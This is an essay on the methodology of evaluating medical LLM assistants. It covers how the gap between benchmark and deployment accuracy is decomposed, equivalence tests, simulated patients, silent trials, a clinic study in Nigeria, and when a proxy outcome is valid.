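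The order should therefore depend on the question. A benchmark designer wants to know how close a test without users can come to the deployment figure, so it makes sense to relax the task assumptions first, which is also the order of the stages. A developer with a product already in use wants to know how much users would gain if the conversations went better. With the invented 70%, perfecting the conversations would raise users from 34% to 70%, a gain of 36 points. The 31 points in the reported split don't estimate that gain.

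Economists have a similar problem when they explain a difference between two groups. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two hospitals with different death rates. An analyst can ask how the first hospital would do with the second one's patients, or how the second would do with the first one's. The two answers may differ, and the paper tests whether they can have opposite signs.

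One study used intensive-care records to compare deaths among men and women in 139 subsets of patients. In one subset, the men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the men's rate. With men as the reference group, the same differences lowered it by 0.7 points, a figure not distinguishable from zero. With simple linear models, switching the reference group reversed the sign of a contribution in 27 of the 139 subsets, but only two reversals were statistically significant at the 5% level. With TabPFN, a more complex model, there were 76 reversals, 19 of them significant.

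Many of the reversals may therefore have been noise, but some were not. Quintero and colleagues advise analysts to always report both directions, and warn that averaging two results with opposite signs hides the disagreement. The same caution applies to Shapley values for benchmark assumptions. An average of 14 points might come from 12 and 16, or from −10 and 38, and a developer would want to know which.

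### What the 30-point remainder contains

Raman and colleagues obtained the outcome share by subtracting 34 from 64. They had no experiment that changed only how users made decisions, so the 30 points include everything the earlier steps left out. Some users may have rejected a correct answer. Others may have misunderstood it, or failed to pick it out when the model mentioned several conditions. The 30 points would also include any difference between how the researchers scored the model's answers and how they scored the users' answers.

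The paper attributes the remaining 30 points to two outcome assumptions, while Raman and colleagues' August summary of the same analysis attributes them all to decision mediation. Neither attribution shows how much the use of a proxy outcome contributed. The trial measured whether users could name the condition, not whether anyone recovered. If naming the condition does not predict recovery well, that problem is in addition to the 61 points.

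The task shares also include errors caused by missing information. The BenchmarkCard for this case lists complete information as a separate task assumption, but the decomposition has no step for it. So when a patient leaves out a symptom, the resulting error counts towards the 12 points for query distribution or the 19 for interaction type. A developer who read the 12 points as a problem of wording might train the model on informal language when the model needed to ask for missing facts.

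Opposite errors can also cancel out within a share of the gap. Participants without an LLM did as well as those with one, so some people could evidently name the condition unaided. Suppose that in 100 conversations the model is right 64 times and the user 34 times. If six of those users were right when the model was wrong, only 28 users kept a correct answer from the model, and 36 ended up wrong although the model was right. The remainder would still be 30, because the first six offset six of the 36.

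This kind of cancellation occurred in the *ChatBench* experiment. On high-school mathematics, the Llama model scored 64% alone and people using it scored 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But across all subjects, people using Llama did worse than the model alone on 39% of questions and better on 44%. A total close to zero therefore doesn't show that all the assumptions hold, because if they did, every $\Gamma_a$ should also be close to zero.

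Whole steps can have opposite signs too. On the same mathematics questions, GPT-4o scored 49% when it had to reply with a single letter after seeing a few worked examples, and 85% when it could reply in ordinary text. People using it scored 70%. The change of reply format contributes −36 points to the gap and the involvement of users contributes +15, for a total of −21. Users lowered the accuracy of the version they used, but someone who saw only the 49% and the 70% would conclude that they raised it. Expressing each assumption's share as a percentage of the gap also makes little sense here.

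The benchmark and the trial may also share assumptions, and these don't show up in the gap. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, point to the assumption that the patient's problem is already clear when testing begins. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message. In one, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning but turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection. In 9 of 12 runs across three models, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or regular medication in that first reply. When a short instruction told the models to ask first, none of the runs gave such early advice, but the models still didn't reliably ask for the decisive facts.

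Four hand-picked cases can't show how common the problem is. But they do show something that the 61 points might not include, because participants in the trial worked on medical scenarios and probably started with a clearer account of the illness than many real patients have.

### Do other studies find a similar split?

Raman and colleagues present their one-trial decomposition as an illustration and say that its numbers may not apply elsewhere.

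A newer benchmark, *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the effect of the conversation step can vary. It turns 1,387 diagnostic cases, most of them from medical exams and journals, into conversations between an LLM acting as the doctor and another acting as the patient. The fifteen models tested were 13 to 39 points less accurate in these conversations than when they received the complete case record at once.

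The task total of 31 points is a fairer comparison for that range than the 19 points for interaction type, because the models lost the complete record, had to question a patient and had to interpret the patient's wording, all in the same step. The 31 points fall well inside the range, which suggests that a large task share is not unique to one trial. Tests with simulated patients can't measure an outcome share, because the doctor model's diagnosis was the final answer.

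The size of a drop also depends on the model's starting score. Phi-4 had the smallest drop, from 33% to 20%, but it also had the lowest score on the complete records, so choosing the model with the smallest drop would have meant choosing one of the worst. Kimi-K2.5 fell by 30 points, to 42%, and was still the most accurate in conversation. Both models lost roughly 40% of their starting scores.

Mohamed and colleagues also varied how the simulated patients spoke while keeping the medical facts the same. Accuracy differed by about 7 or 8 points between patients with the least and the most education. Few studies measure the effect of wording inside a conversation, which the missing interaction-first order would require. The difference is smaller than both the reported 12 points and the invented 16. But the comparison doesn't include a doctor's wording, and an LLM playing a patient with little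 schooling may not write as such a patient would.

Chang and colleagues provide a rough check on the even split between task and outcome. They examined more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. In 36% of these, the model had given the correct answer but the user did not submit it. In the other 64%, the model had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, so the problem arose before the user decided. For Llama, that share was 77%.

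That is a larger task share than the 51% in the medical trial. The comparison is loose, because Chang and colleagues counted only the losses here, not the cases where users corrected the model, and another LLM sorted the conversations. People may also find it easier to recognise a correct answer among four options than to choose the right diagnosis from a long reply. Still, there is no reason to expect a new product's gap to split evenly.

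### What the ranking is still good for

Raman and colleagues want a rough ranking that helps an evaluator decide what to test, not precise shares. They regard an assumption as robustly important if its share is large in several orders. They report only one order for the trial, so none of the three shares has met that standard yet. They also give no margins of error for the four accuracy figures. The difference between 12 and 19 points is too small to justify ignoring either patients' wording or conversation.

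The case for studying users doesn't depend on the order in which the assumptions are corrected. Accuracy was 64% in a test with patients' own messages and full conversations, but users reached only 34%. A developer who corrected both task assumptions and then stopped would have overestimated users' accuracy by 30 points. This comparison is stronger evidence for Raman and colleagues' main argument than the claim that each type of assumption explains half the gap.

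The ranking can also help with the budget if the evaluator checks whether it stays the same when the assumptions are tested in a different order. With two task assumptions, this check takes one extra test, such as having doctors hold the conversations. If the same assumption has the larger share in both orders, the developer can reasonably work on it first. If the ranking reverses, the shares give no clear reason to start with either, and the developer can begin with whichever is cheaper to fix.

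Evaluators should publish the accuracy under each condition and the order they used, as well as the shares. Another researcher can add a missing condition and recalculate the shares if they have the accuracies (95, 83, 64 and 34), but not if they have only a summary such as "half task, half outcome".

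## How can one test whether benchmark conversations resemble real ones?

To test a task assumption, Raman and colleagues propose comparing prompt–response pairs from the benchmark with pairs from deployment, under the hypothesis that both have the same distribution:

$$H_0: P_B = P_D$$

The evaluator takes a sample from each and rejects the hypothesis if the samples differ by more than chance would usually produce.

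The evaluator must first choose what to measure, because no single number sums up a set of conversations. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) lists several options from research on search engines and chatbots, including the length of queries, the terms in them, and the mix of "dialogue acts", such as asking a question or confirming a detail. A classifier two-sample test leaves the choice to a program. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of benchmark and real conversations, trains the program to tell them apart, and tests it on conversations not used in training. Accuracy of about 50% means the program has found no difference, while 90% means the conversations clearly differ, though the evaluator may not learn how.

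### What a comparison of the text can miss

The result depends heavily on sample size. Suppose that 20% of benchmark prompts and 35% of patients' messages omit how long a symptom has lasted. With 50 messages of each kind, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about 40% of the time. With 10,000 of each, it would nearly always distinguish 20% from 22%, a difference that may not matter in practice.

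More data also doesn't show which differences matter. Patients' spelling mistakes may be harmless, while a seemingly trivial change can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) gave LLMs the same patients' examination, laboratory and imaging results in different orders. One model's accuracy on one disease varied by 18 percentage points.

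Even if $P_B$ and $P_D$ were identical, performance could differ, because whether an answer is right depends on facts outside the text. Two people might send the same message about a headache and get the same advice to rest. That advice could be right for one, who has a migraine, and dangerous for the other, who has bleeding around the brain and didn't mention that the pain came on suddenly.

### Testing for equal performance instead

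The evaluator mainly wants to know whether the model does about as well in real conversations as in the benchmark's, and an equivalence test addresses that directly. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the model's accuracy on the two kinds of conversation, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference that the evaluator is willing to ignore. The hypotheses are then

$$H_0: |\Delta| \geq \varepsilon \qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \varepsilon$$

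The evaluator now assumes that the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests, one to rule out that performance is worse by $\varepsilon$ or more and the other to rule out that it is better by $\varepsilon$ or more. In practice, the evaluator can calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$.

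Suppose a model answers correctly in 80% of benchmark conversations and 78% of real ones, and the evaluator has set a margin of 5 points.

| Conversations of each kind | 90% interval for the drop, in points | Ordinary test finds a difference | Equivalence test passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −11 to 15 | No | No |
| 2,000 | −0.1 to 4.1 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

With 50 conversations, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the benchmark is realistic, because the data are also compatible with a drop of 15 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against this mistake in a related setting, where developers claim that a compressed model is as good as the original because a test found no significant difference.

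The case in the bottom row also occurs in practice. *NOLLI* (2026) presents a set of puzzles in English and Korean and tests whether each model's accuracy in the two languages is equivalent within a margin of 10 points. An ordinary test found a difference between the languages for four models, but none of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test.

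The evaluator must set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could widen it until the model passed. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was a small fraction of the spread in scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points, so that readers could apply their own margin. For medical advice, the consequences of wrong answers seem a better basis for the margin than the spread of scores. A 5-point drop means one more wrong answer in every 20 conversations, and whether that is tolerable depends on what those answers lead to.

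About 100 conversations of each kind will usually reveal a drop as large as the 19 points in the medical-assistant trial, but ruling out a drop of 5 points takes far more. If the model's true accuracy is 80% in both settings, the evaluator needs about 1,100 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point drop, or about 270 for a 10-point drop.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases needed. The evaluator can present each case in two versions, for instance in a doctor's words and in a patient's. If the model is right on both or wrong on both in 90% of cases, about 340 cases are enough for the 5-point margin.

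An equivalence test on overall accuracy can miss a serious failure. If 5% of conversations concern emergencies and accuracy on those falls by 40 points, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. The evaluator should therefore test the most dangerous kinds of conversation separately, which requires enough examples of each.

### Where realistic conversations come from

All of these tests need realistic material to compare the benchmark with. The usual sources differ in who supplies the material and whether that person can react to the model.

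| Source | Who supplies the material | Can the user react to the model? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded queries | Real users, at an earlier date | No | Follow-up messages answer some other system or person |
| Simulated users | Another LLM | Yes | It may not behave like a person |
| Actors | People playing a scripted case | Yes | They are not ill or worried |
| Live conversations | People with problems of their own | Yes | The right answer is often unknown |
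| Silent trial | Live cases as they arrive | No | Nobody sees the output |

The sources are ordered roughly by increasing realism, but a more realistic source isn't better in every respect. A recorded message contains a real patient's words, which a simulated user can only imitate, but only the simulated user can answer a question.

### Recorded queries and hospital records

The easiest check is to examine what a benchmark contains, which doesn't require running the model being evaluated. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) did this for six public benchmarks for health AI. It used GPT-5.2 to label 18,707 consumer queries by topic, purpose and format. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 and found 97% of the labels reasonable.

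Of these queries, 91.9% were single questions. Only 5.2% included laboratory results, and 0.6% included text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary. Queries about self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7%. Most of the queries about suicidal thoughts came from old forum posts, and only nine were in the newer benchmarks built around conversations and data from wearable devices.

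Rajkomar and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with visits to doctors. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the benchmark queries, but chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. A hypothetical model that answered 60% of chronic-disease questions and 90% of all others correctly would score 88% with the benchmarks' mix of questions but 78% with the doctors' mix.

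People may bring different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor, though, so office visits are only a rough guide to $P_D$. Some of the gaps may also come from the labelling. Only 4.6% of queries referred to someone over 65, but many older people don't state their age. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide little evidence about how models perform on the missing topics, not that models do worse on them.

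Hospital records can partly fill this gap because they contain real cases with recorded diagnoses. Hager and colleagues built an early test from the records of 2,400 patients who came to a Boston emergency department with one of four abdominal conditions. According to Raman and colleagues, models score up to 15% lower on these cases than on licensing exams.

That figure compares different questions, so it reflects several changes at once. Hager and colleagues also measured the effect of a single change on the same hospital data. Three models based on Llama 2 received either all the relevant information at once or only the patient's history, in which case they had to request examinations and tests. Having to request the information lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points, to between 46% and 55%. Even with all the information, the five models tested against doctors were 16 to 25 points less accurate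 than the doctors.

These results are now out of date. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on 546 emergency admissions from the same hospital database, covering 12 diseases. LLM agents that chose their own tests reached 86% to 92% diagnostic accuracy. In earlier work, four physicians had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a related sample of 290 admissions. On pancreatitis, the newer agents reached at least 94%, compared with 44% for one of the models in the 2024 study. They still did badly on a few diseases, including pneumonia, where they reached no more than 53%, though there were only 21 such cases.

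In record-based tests, even a better model can obtain only the results of medical tests that doctors actually ordered, so an evaluator can't see what would have happened if the model had investigated something else. Clinicians also wrote most of the text, so a model that does well has shown that it can work with hospital notes without having had to understand a patient's own account.

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 87 tasks from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages. Most of the tasks come from health records or case reports, but 19 come from online consultations between patients and doctors. The best of 95 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 55.5 out of 100. This score averages several different measures, so it isn't the percentage of answers the model got right.

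The best score on BRIDGE without worked examples was only 44.8. Giving the models five examples improved 91 of the 95, so part of the difficulty was identifying what kind of answer the task required. BRIDGE covers jobs such as assigning billing codes and extracting facts from notes, and it may closely resemble deployment for a hospital that wants a model for those jobs. Its text is realistic, but its tasks are the wrong ones for testing a chatbot that advises patients at home.

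### Simulated users

Many recent benchmarks use an LLM to play the user. This is cheap, the simulated user can answer questions, and the evaluator knows the right answer because the simulated user works from a script. This method relies on the task assumption that simulated users behave like people, which several studies have tested by giving both the same tasks.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared the people in its trial with simulated patients. GPT-4o, prompted to play a patient without medical knowledge, held 300 conversations with the trial's three LLMs about its ten scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, compared with about 34% for people. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and LLM, either all ten chose the right level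 of care or none did.

One test is whether simulated patients struggle with the same scenarios as people. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the two groups' scores for naming conditions. The simulated patients both held the conversation and made the final decision, so these results don't show how much of the difference arose in the conversation and how much in the choice afterwards.

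A study of customer service separates these better, because success depended on what the model did during the conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an LLM agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. The researchers had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

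In the transcripts, only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short when it played the customer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details all at once. Real medical conversations seem to differ from scripts in the same way. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message contained only part of the necessary information.

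Simulated users can understate an agent's success as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels based on how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user. With Americans, the agent's success rate was 31% on tasks where it had been 0% with the simulator, and 39% on tasks where it had been 60%.

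Success averaged 50% across the levels with simulated users, by design, and 45% with Americans, but the typical difference at a given level was 15 points. Chance may explain some of that difference. Five runs per task are too few to measure its difficulty precisely, and if a task had no successes in those runs, its success rate can only stay at zero or rise when someone tries it again. Chance would not easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

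The simulator also represented some people better than others. The typical difference was 12 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39% of the time, compared with 51% for the first). A developer who used only simulated users would have missed this. In a separate test on all 115 shop tasks, replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points, so Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results from several simulators.

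For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used LLMs for mathematics tutoring or writing documents. They gave simulators profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles. The simulators' ratings of the assistants then had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. A simulator can therefore be useful for comparing assistants even if it overestimates how well all of them do.

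Making simulators more realistic has proved difficult. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt describing the differences they had found, the simulator's score on their overall index of human likeness fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Training on real conversations may work better. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports that a small model trained this way produced fairly realistic customers, whereas GPT-4o-mini with only a prompt did very badly with human judges and on a classifier two-sample test. But four specialised simulators in the τ-bench study did not close the gap. A simulator must pursue the customer's goal as well as sound like a customer, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that these four had trouble following complicated instructions.

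In medicine, too, sounding human is weak evidence of realism. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), people had trouble telling the replies of 44 LLM-generated patients from human ones, but a language analysis found the LLM's replies more formal and less emotionally varied. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared LLM-generated patients with human actors in respiratory cases. The medical content was similar, but the LLMs used too few hesitations and fillers. Neither finding shows whether a medical chatbot would perform as well with humans as with LLM-generated patients.

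Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the models rank in the same order. This seems sensible for choosing between models, but a ranking alone doesn't show how accurate a model will be in deployment. An evaluator who needs that estimate has to get it from the conversations with people.

### Actors and live conversations

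Human actors cost more than simulators, but they naturally get confused and forget details. They also work from a script, so the evaluator can score the model against a known diagnosis. Google's researchers used trained patient actors when they developed AMIE, a diagnostic chatbot. Most participants in the studies above were in effect untrained actors, since they described symptoms or orders that were not their own.

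Scripted scenarios describe symptoms that real patients would have to notice and put into words themselves. Bean and colleagues added irrelevant details to their scenarios so that participants had to decide what mattered, but they acknowledge that the scenarios could not reproduce the stress of fearing that one's symptoms are life-threatening.

When people bring their own health questions to a live conversation, there is no script and so no known correct answer. Clinicians can judge the transcripts, but they see only what the patient chose to type. A later diagnosis is a better standard, but it takes time, and some participants will never see a doctor. For a test of task assumptions, a reasonable compromise is to use live conversations to learn how people write and what they leave out, then reproduce those habits in scripted cases with known answers.

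These recordings also become outdated when the developer replaces the model, because the patient's recorded replies may not fit the new model's questions. Opening messages stay usable for longer, at least until people change how they write to chatbots.

### Silent trials

A silent trial runs a system on live cases but hides its output from the people making the decisions. This tests the system with the equipment, records and patients of the place where people will use it, and a wrong prediction harms nobody because nobody acts on it.

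*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from a children's hospital in Toronto. The system was an image classifier, not a language model. It used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

They measured the model's performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

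The model's AUC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original collection but 0.50 in the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys between August and December 2020. The model flagged every kidney in the trial at the alarm threshold the team had chosen.

The team found that the new patients were younger than the original ones, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Both differences were statistically significant, but giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85.

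Kwong and colleagues had found this fix by experimenting on the same 523 kidneys, so they needed new cases to confirm it. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. But the model wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% in the original test.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) comment in *AI as an intervention* that reviewing the differences between the two populations beforehand could have saved time and resources. Checking the files might have done so, but comparing only the patients would have pointed to age and side, which differed but had little effect on performance. The silent trial found the problem because it measured performance with every change present, including changes nobody had thought to look for.

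There are still few published examples. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies that met its criteria for evidence on clinical AI after development. It separates studies that produced live predictions without guiding care from studies of systems in use, and describes the former, the phase between development and use, as conceptually unsettled.

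Silent trials suit language models whose input would exist without them. A hospital could have an LLM summarise each new patient's record, then compare the hidden summaries with what the doctors wrote. A chatbot is harder to test this way, because a patient who can't see its first reply can't answer it, and the conversation ends after one message. A silent trial of a chatbot can therefore test the query distribution but not the interaction type.

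A silent trial also can't show how people react to the model's output, because they never see it. Joshi and colleagues argue that clinical AI improves patients' health only by changing what someone does, and a silent trial deliberately leaves those decisions unchanged. In the kidney case, the AUC would have been 0.91 whether surgeons would have trusted the model's warnings or learned to ignore them after too many false alarms.

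## How can one test what people do with the answers, and whether it helps them?

To see how a model's output affects people, an evaluator has to show it to them, which a silent trial does not do. Two separate questions are whether people act on the output (decision mediation) and whether the measured result stands for the one that matters (the proxy outcome).

The two questions need different experiments. To test whether the output changes people's decisions (decision mediation), the evaluator varies whether they see it and records what they decide. To test whether a proxy reflects the final result, the evaluator has to record both for the same people, which usually takes much longer.

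### Testing decision mediation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) sets out a design for settings where a person must make the final decision. The evaluator randomly selects the cases in which the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation, then compares the person's decisions with and without it and the decisions the AI would have made alone. The people affected don't know whether the decision-maker saw a recommendation, so the recommendation can affect their outcomes only through the decision. This blinding is impossible for a chatbot that advises patients directly, because the patient is also the decision-maker and may feel calmer after talking to it, whatever they decide.

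To interpret a disappointing result, an evaluator has to compare people using the AI with both the AI alone and people working without it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which the AI outscored the control group by up to 15.5 percentage points, yet people with access to it did not necessarily do better. The AI could have helped them, but they failed to benefit from it. The paper also reports an experiment in which an AI that listed evidence for and against each option failed to improve people's decisions. That AI may have been no better than the participants, in which case the remedy would be a better model.

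The evaluator also has to know which decision was right, and in medicine, whether they can find out often depends on what the doctor decided. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an AI that checks electrocardiograms, which are cheap and common, for structural heart disease. The diagnosis is confirmed only for patients who also had an echocardiogram, a much more expensive test. Doctors had a reason to choose those patients, so the AI's accuracy may be different for everyone else. One remedy is to give echocardiograms to a broad group of patients, whether or not their doctors ordered one.

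An evaluator can measure a model's influence by recording each decision before and after the person sees the output, and counting only the decisions that changed. The rate of agreement between people and the model is a poor measure of influence, because people would often have made the same decision without the model.

### The Nigerian clinic study

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this before-and-after design at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The users were community health workers with a three-year diploma, who are often the main providers of care in understaffed public clinics.

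Each patient first saw a health worker, who wrote a care plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The worker sent the plan to an LLM, read its feedback and wrote a revised plan. The patient then saw a physician, who examined them independently and treated them. Research staff offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, if the physician had not already ordered them. Finally, the physician rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order, without knowing which one was written after the feedback.

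The study covered 660 visits and 21 health workers between January and May 2025. For the first few weeks, a software error meant physicians always read the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used physicians' ratings only from the 491 later visits. The main results are based on 450 of those visits.

Because each pair of plans came from the same worker and concerned the same patient, differences between patients can't explain the results. But no group of workers revised their plans without feedback. Workers may improve a plan just by looking at it again, and they may take less care over the first draft if they expect feedback. Both effects would make the LLM seem more useful than it was, so they can't explain a finding of little benefit.

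The workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54% in response to the feedback. They said the LLM had helped them provide better care in 95% of encounters and reported an error in only 0.5%. In the exit survey, however, 56% agreed that the LLM sometimes made errors. Workers had to explain in writing any error they reported during a visit, which may be why they reported so few errors.

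Other measures gave a less favourable picture.

| Measure | Cases | Before feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers found an error in the plan | 59 selected visits | 63% | −16 points |
| Treating physicians found an error in the plan | The same 59 visits | 93% | −4 points, not significant |
| Treating physicians found an error in the plan | 450 visits | 64% | −1 point, not significant |
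| Worker ordered no test for a patient with anaemia | 449 patients | 10.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |
| Wrong, missing or needless treatment for the three conditions | 1,416 pairs of patient and condition | 7.4% | −0.4 points, not significant |

The third row is fairly strong evidence that any effect was small. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −4 to +2 points. If the feedback had corrected one in ten of the faulty plans, the drop would have been more than 6 points, which is outside that interval. Physicians saw slightly fewer plans with missing medication (down 2.5 points from 38%) or missing care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%). They also counted more tests that were unlikely to be useful, up from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

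Imperfect blinding doesn't seem to explain these ratings. Physicians who guessed which plan was assisted were right 58% of the time, and they rated a plan more favorably when they believed it was assisted, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the estimates.

The laboratory results were mixed. Orders for malaria tests in patients who turned out not to have malaria fell from 52% of patients to 48%, but the equivalent figure rose from 7% to 11% for urinary tract infection and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. Detection did not rise significantly for any of the three. Only 15 patients had malaria and 15 had a urinary tract infection, too few for a firm conclusion. Anaemia offered more room for improvement, because 49 patients had it. Workers ordered the test for four of them before the feedback and five after it, while ordering 27 extra tests.

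### Which advice did the workers follow?

The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, judge whether following each recommendation would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. About 53% would have brought the plans closer, 35% would have moved them further apart, and the effect of the rest was unclear.

Workers followed 34% of the recommendations. The published averages imply that they followed 37% of those that brought the plans closer and 34% of those that moved them apart, so they barely distinguished between the two. They did better on prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the helpful changes and 35% of the unhelpful ones. On laboratory tests the figures were 48% and 45%. A developer who relies on a "human in the loop" to catch bad advice would want these figures for each type of advice, because the overall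 rate doesn't show these differences.

The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, though. The physicians ordered an anaemia test for only four of the 49 patients who had anaemia. If the LLM suggested the test for one of the other 45, GPT-5 would have counted that good advice as a move away from the physician's plan, so some of the 35% may have been right.

The advice could also have been poor because the workers had recorded too little about their patients. To check, the researchers replaced the workers' notes on symptoms and examinations with the physicians' notes and generated the feedback again. Advice on tests improved, with helpful recommendations rising from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and unhelpful ones falling from 0.49 to 0.42. But the LLM still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's. Better notes would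 therefore have closed only a small part of the gap.

### Why did the reviewers and the physicians disagree?

The academic reviewers were three doctors with four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine. Two of them rated each of the 59 visits from the written records. The researchers picked these visits because the treating physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so the reviewers' preference for the assisted plans can't be generalised to ordinary visits.

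The comparison between reviewers and physicians is fairer, since both rated the same 59 visits. Their difference on errors, 16 points against 4, could still be chance. Their difference on harm is harder to attribute to chance, because the two groups favored opposite plans. Reviewers named the assisted plan as the less harmful one 25 points more often than the unassisted plan, and physicians named it 7 points less often.

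The favourable result also came from a secondary outcome, the reviewers' ratings. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, had fixed four primary outcomes before the study began, three based on the treating physicians' ratings and one on the laboratory results. Without such a plan, a developer could have reported the reviewers' ratings and left out the physicians'.

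When the researchers read the cases, the disagreement seemed to be mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback led workers to do more for these patients, and the reviewers valued this more than the physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The reviewers had more training and may have understood the future risks better. Or the physicians, who had met the patients, may have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work for them in the long run.

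The instructions to the LLM were closer to the physicians' view. They described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition, and noted that patients rarely made return visits. Yet in the only example of feedback the researchers published, for a patient with a painful joint, the LLM's first recommendation was to recheck and manage her blood pressure.

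Only the patients' later health could show who was right, and the study couldn't provide that evidence because, for ethical reasons, nobody received treatment based on a worker's plan. Raman and colleagues contrast the workers' good opinion of the LLM with the testing decisions, but those decisions are also a proxy, though one closer to the patient's health.

### When is a proxy outcome valid?

A correlation between the proxy and the outcome doesn't show that improving the proxy will improve the outcome. Suppose patients do better when reviewers rate their care plans highly. This could happen because careful health workers write clear plans and also notice danger signs. In that case, an LLM that tidies up the writing would raise the ratings without making the workers more careful or helping the patients.

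The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion in 1989. Let $W$ indicate whether a person had the tool, $S$ the proxy, $Y$ the outcome that matters, and $X$ the facts known beforehand, such as age. The proxy is valid if

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

which means that $Y$ is statistically independent of $W$ once $S$ and $X$ are known. In the example, patients with equally rated plans would have to do equally well whether or not an LLM had helped. They wouldn't, because an assisted plan with a high rating may come from a less careful worker than an unassisted plan with the same rating.

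A proxy can fail the criterion in two ways. The tool may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy, as when a chatbot improves a patient's choice of clinic but also frightens them out of taking their medicine. Or the proxy and the outcome may share a hidden cause, such as a worker's carefulness. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) stresses that a hidden cause can invalidate a proxy even when the tool affects the outcome only through the proxy.

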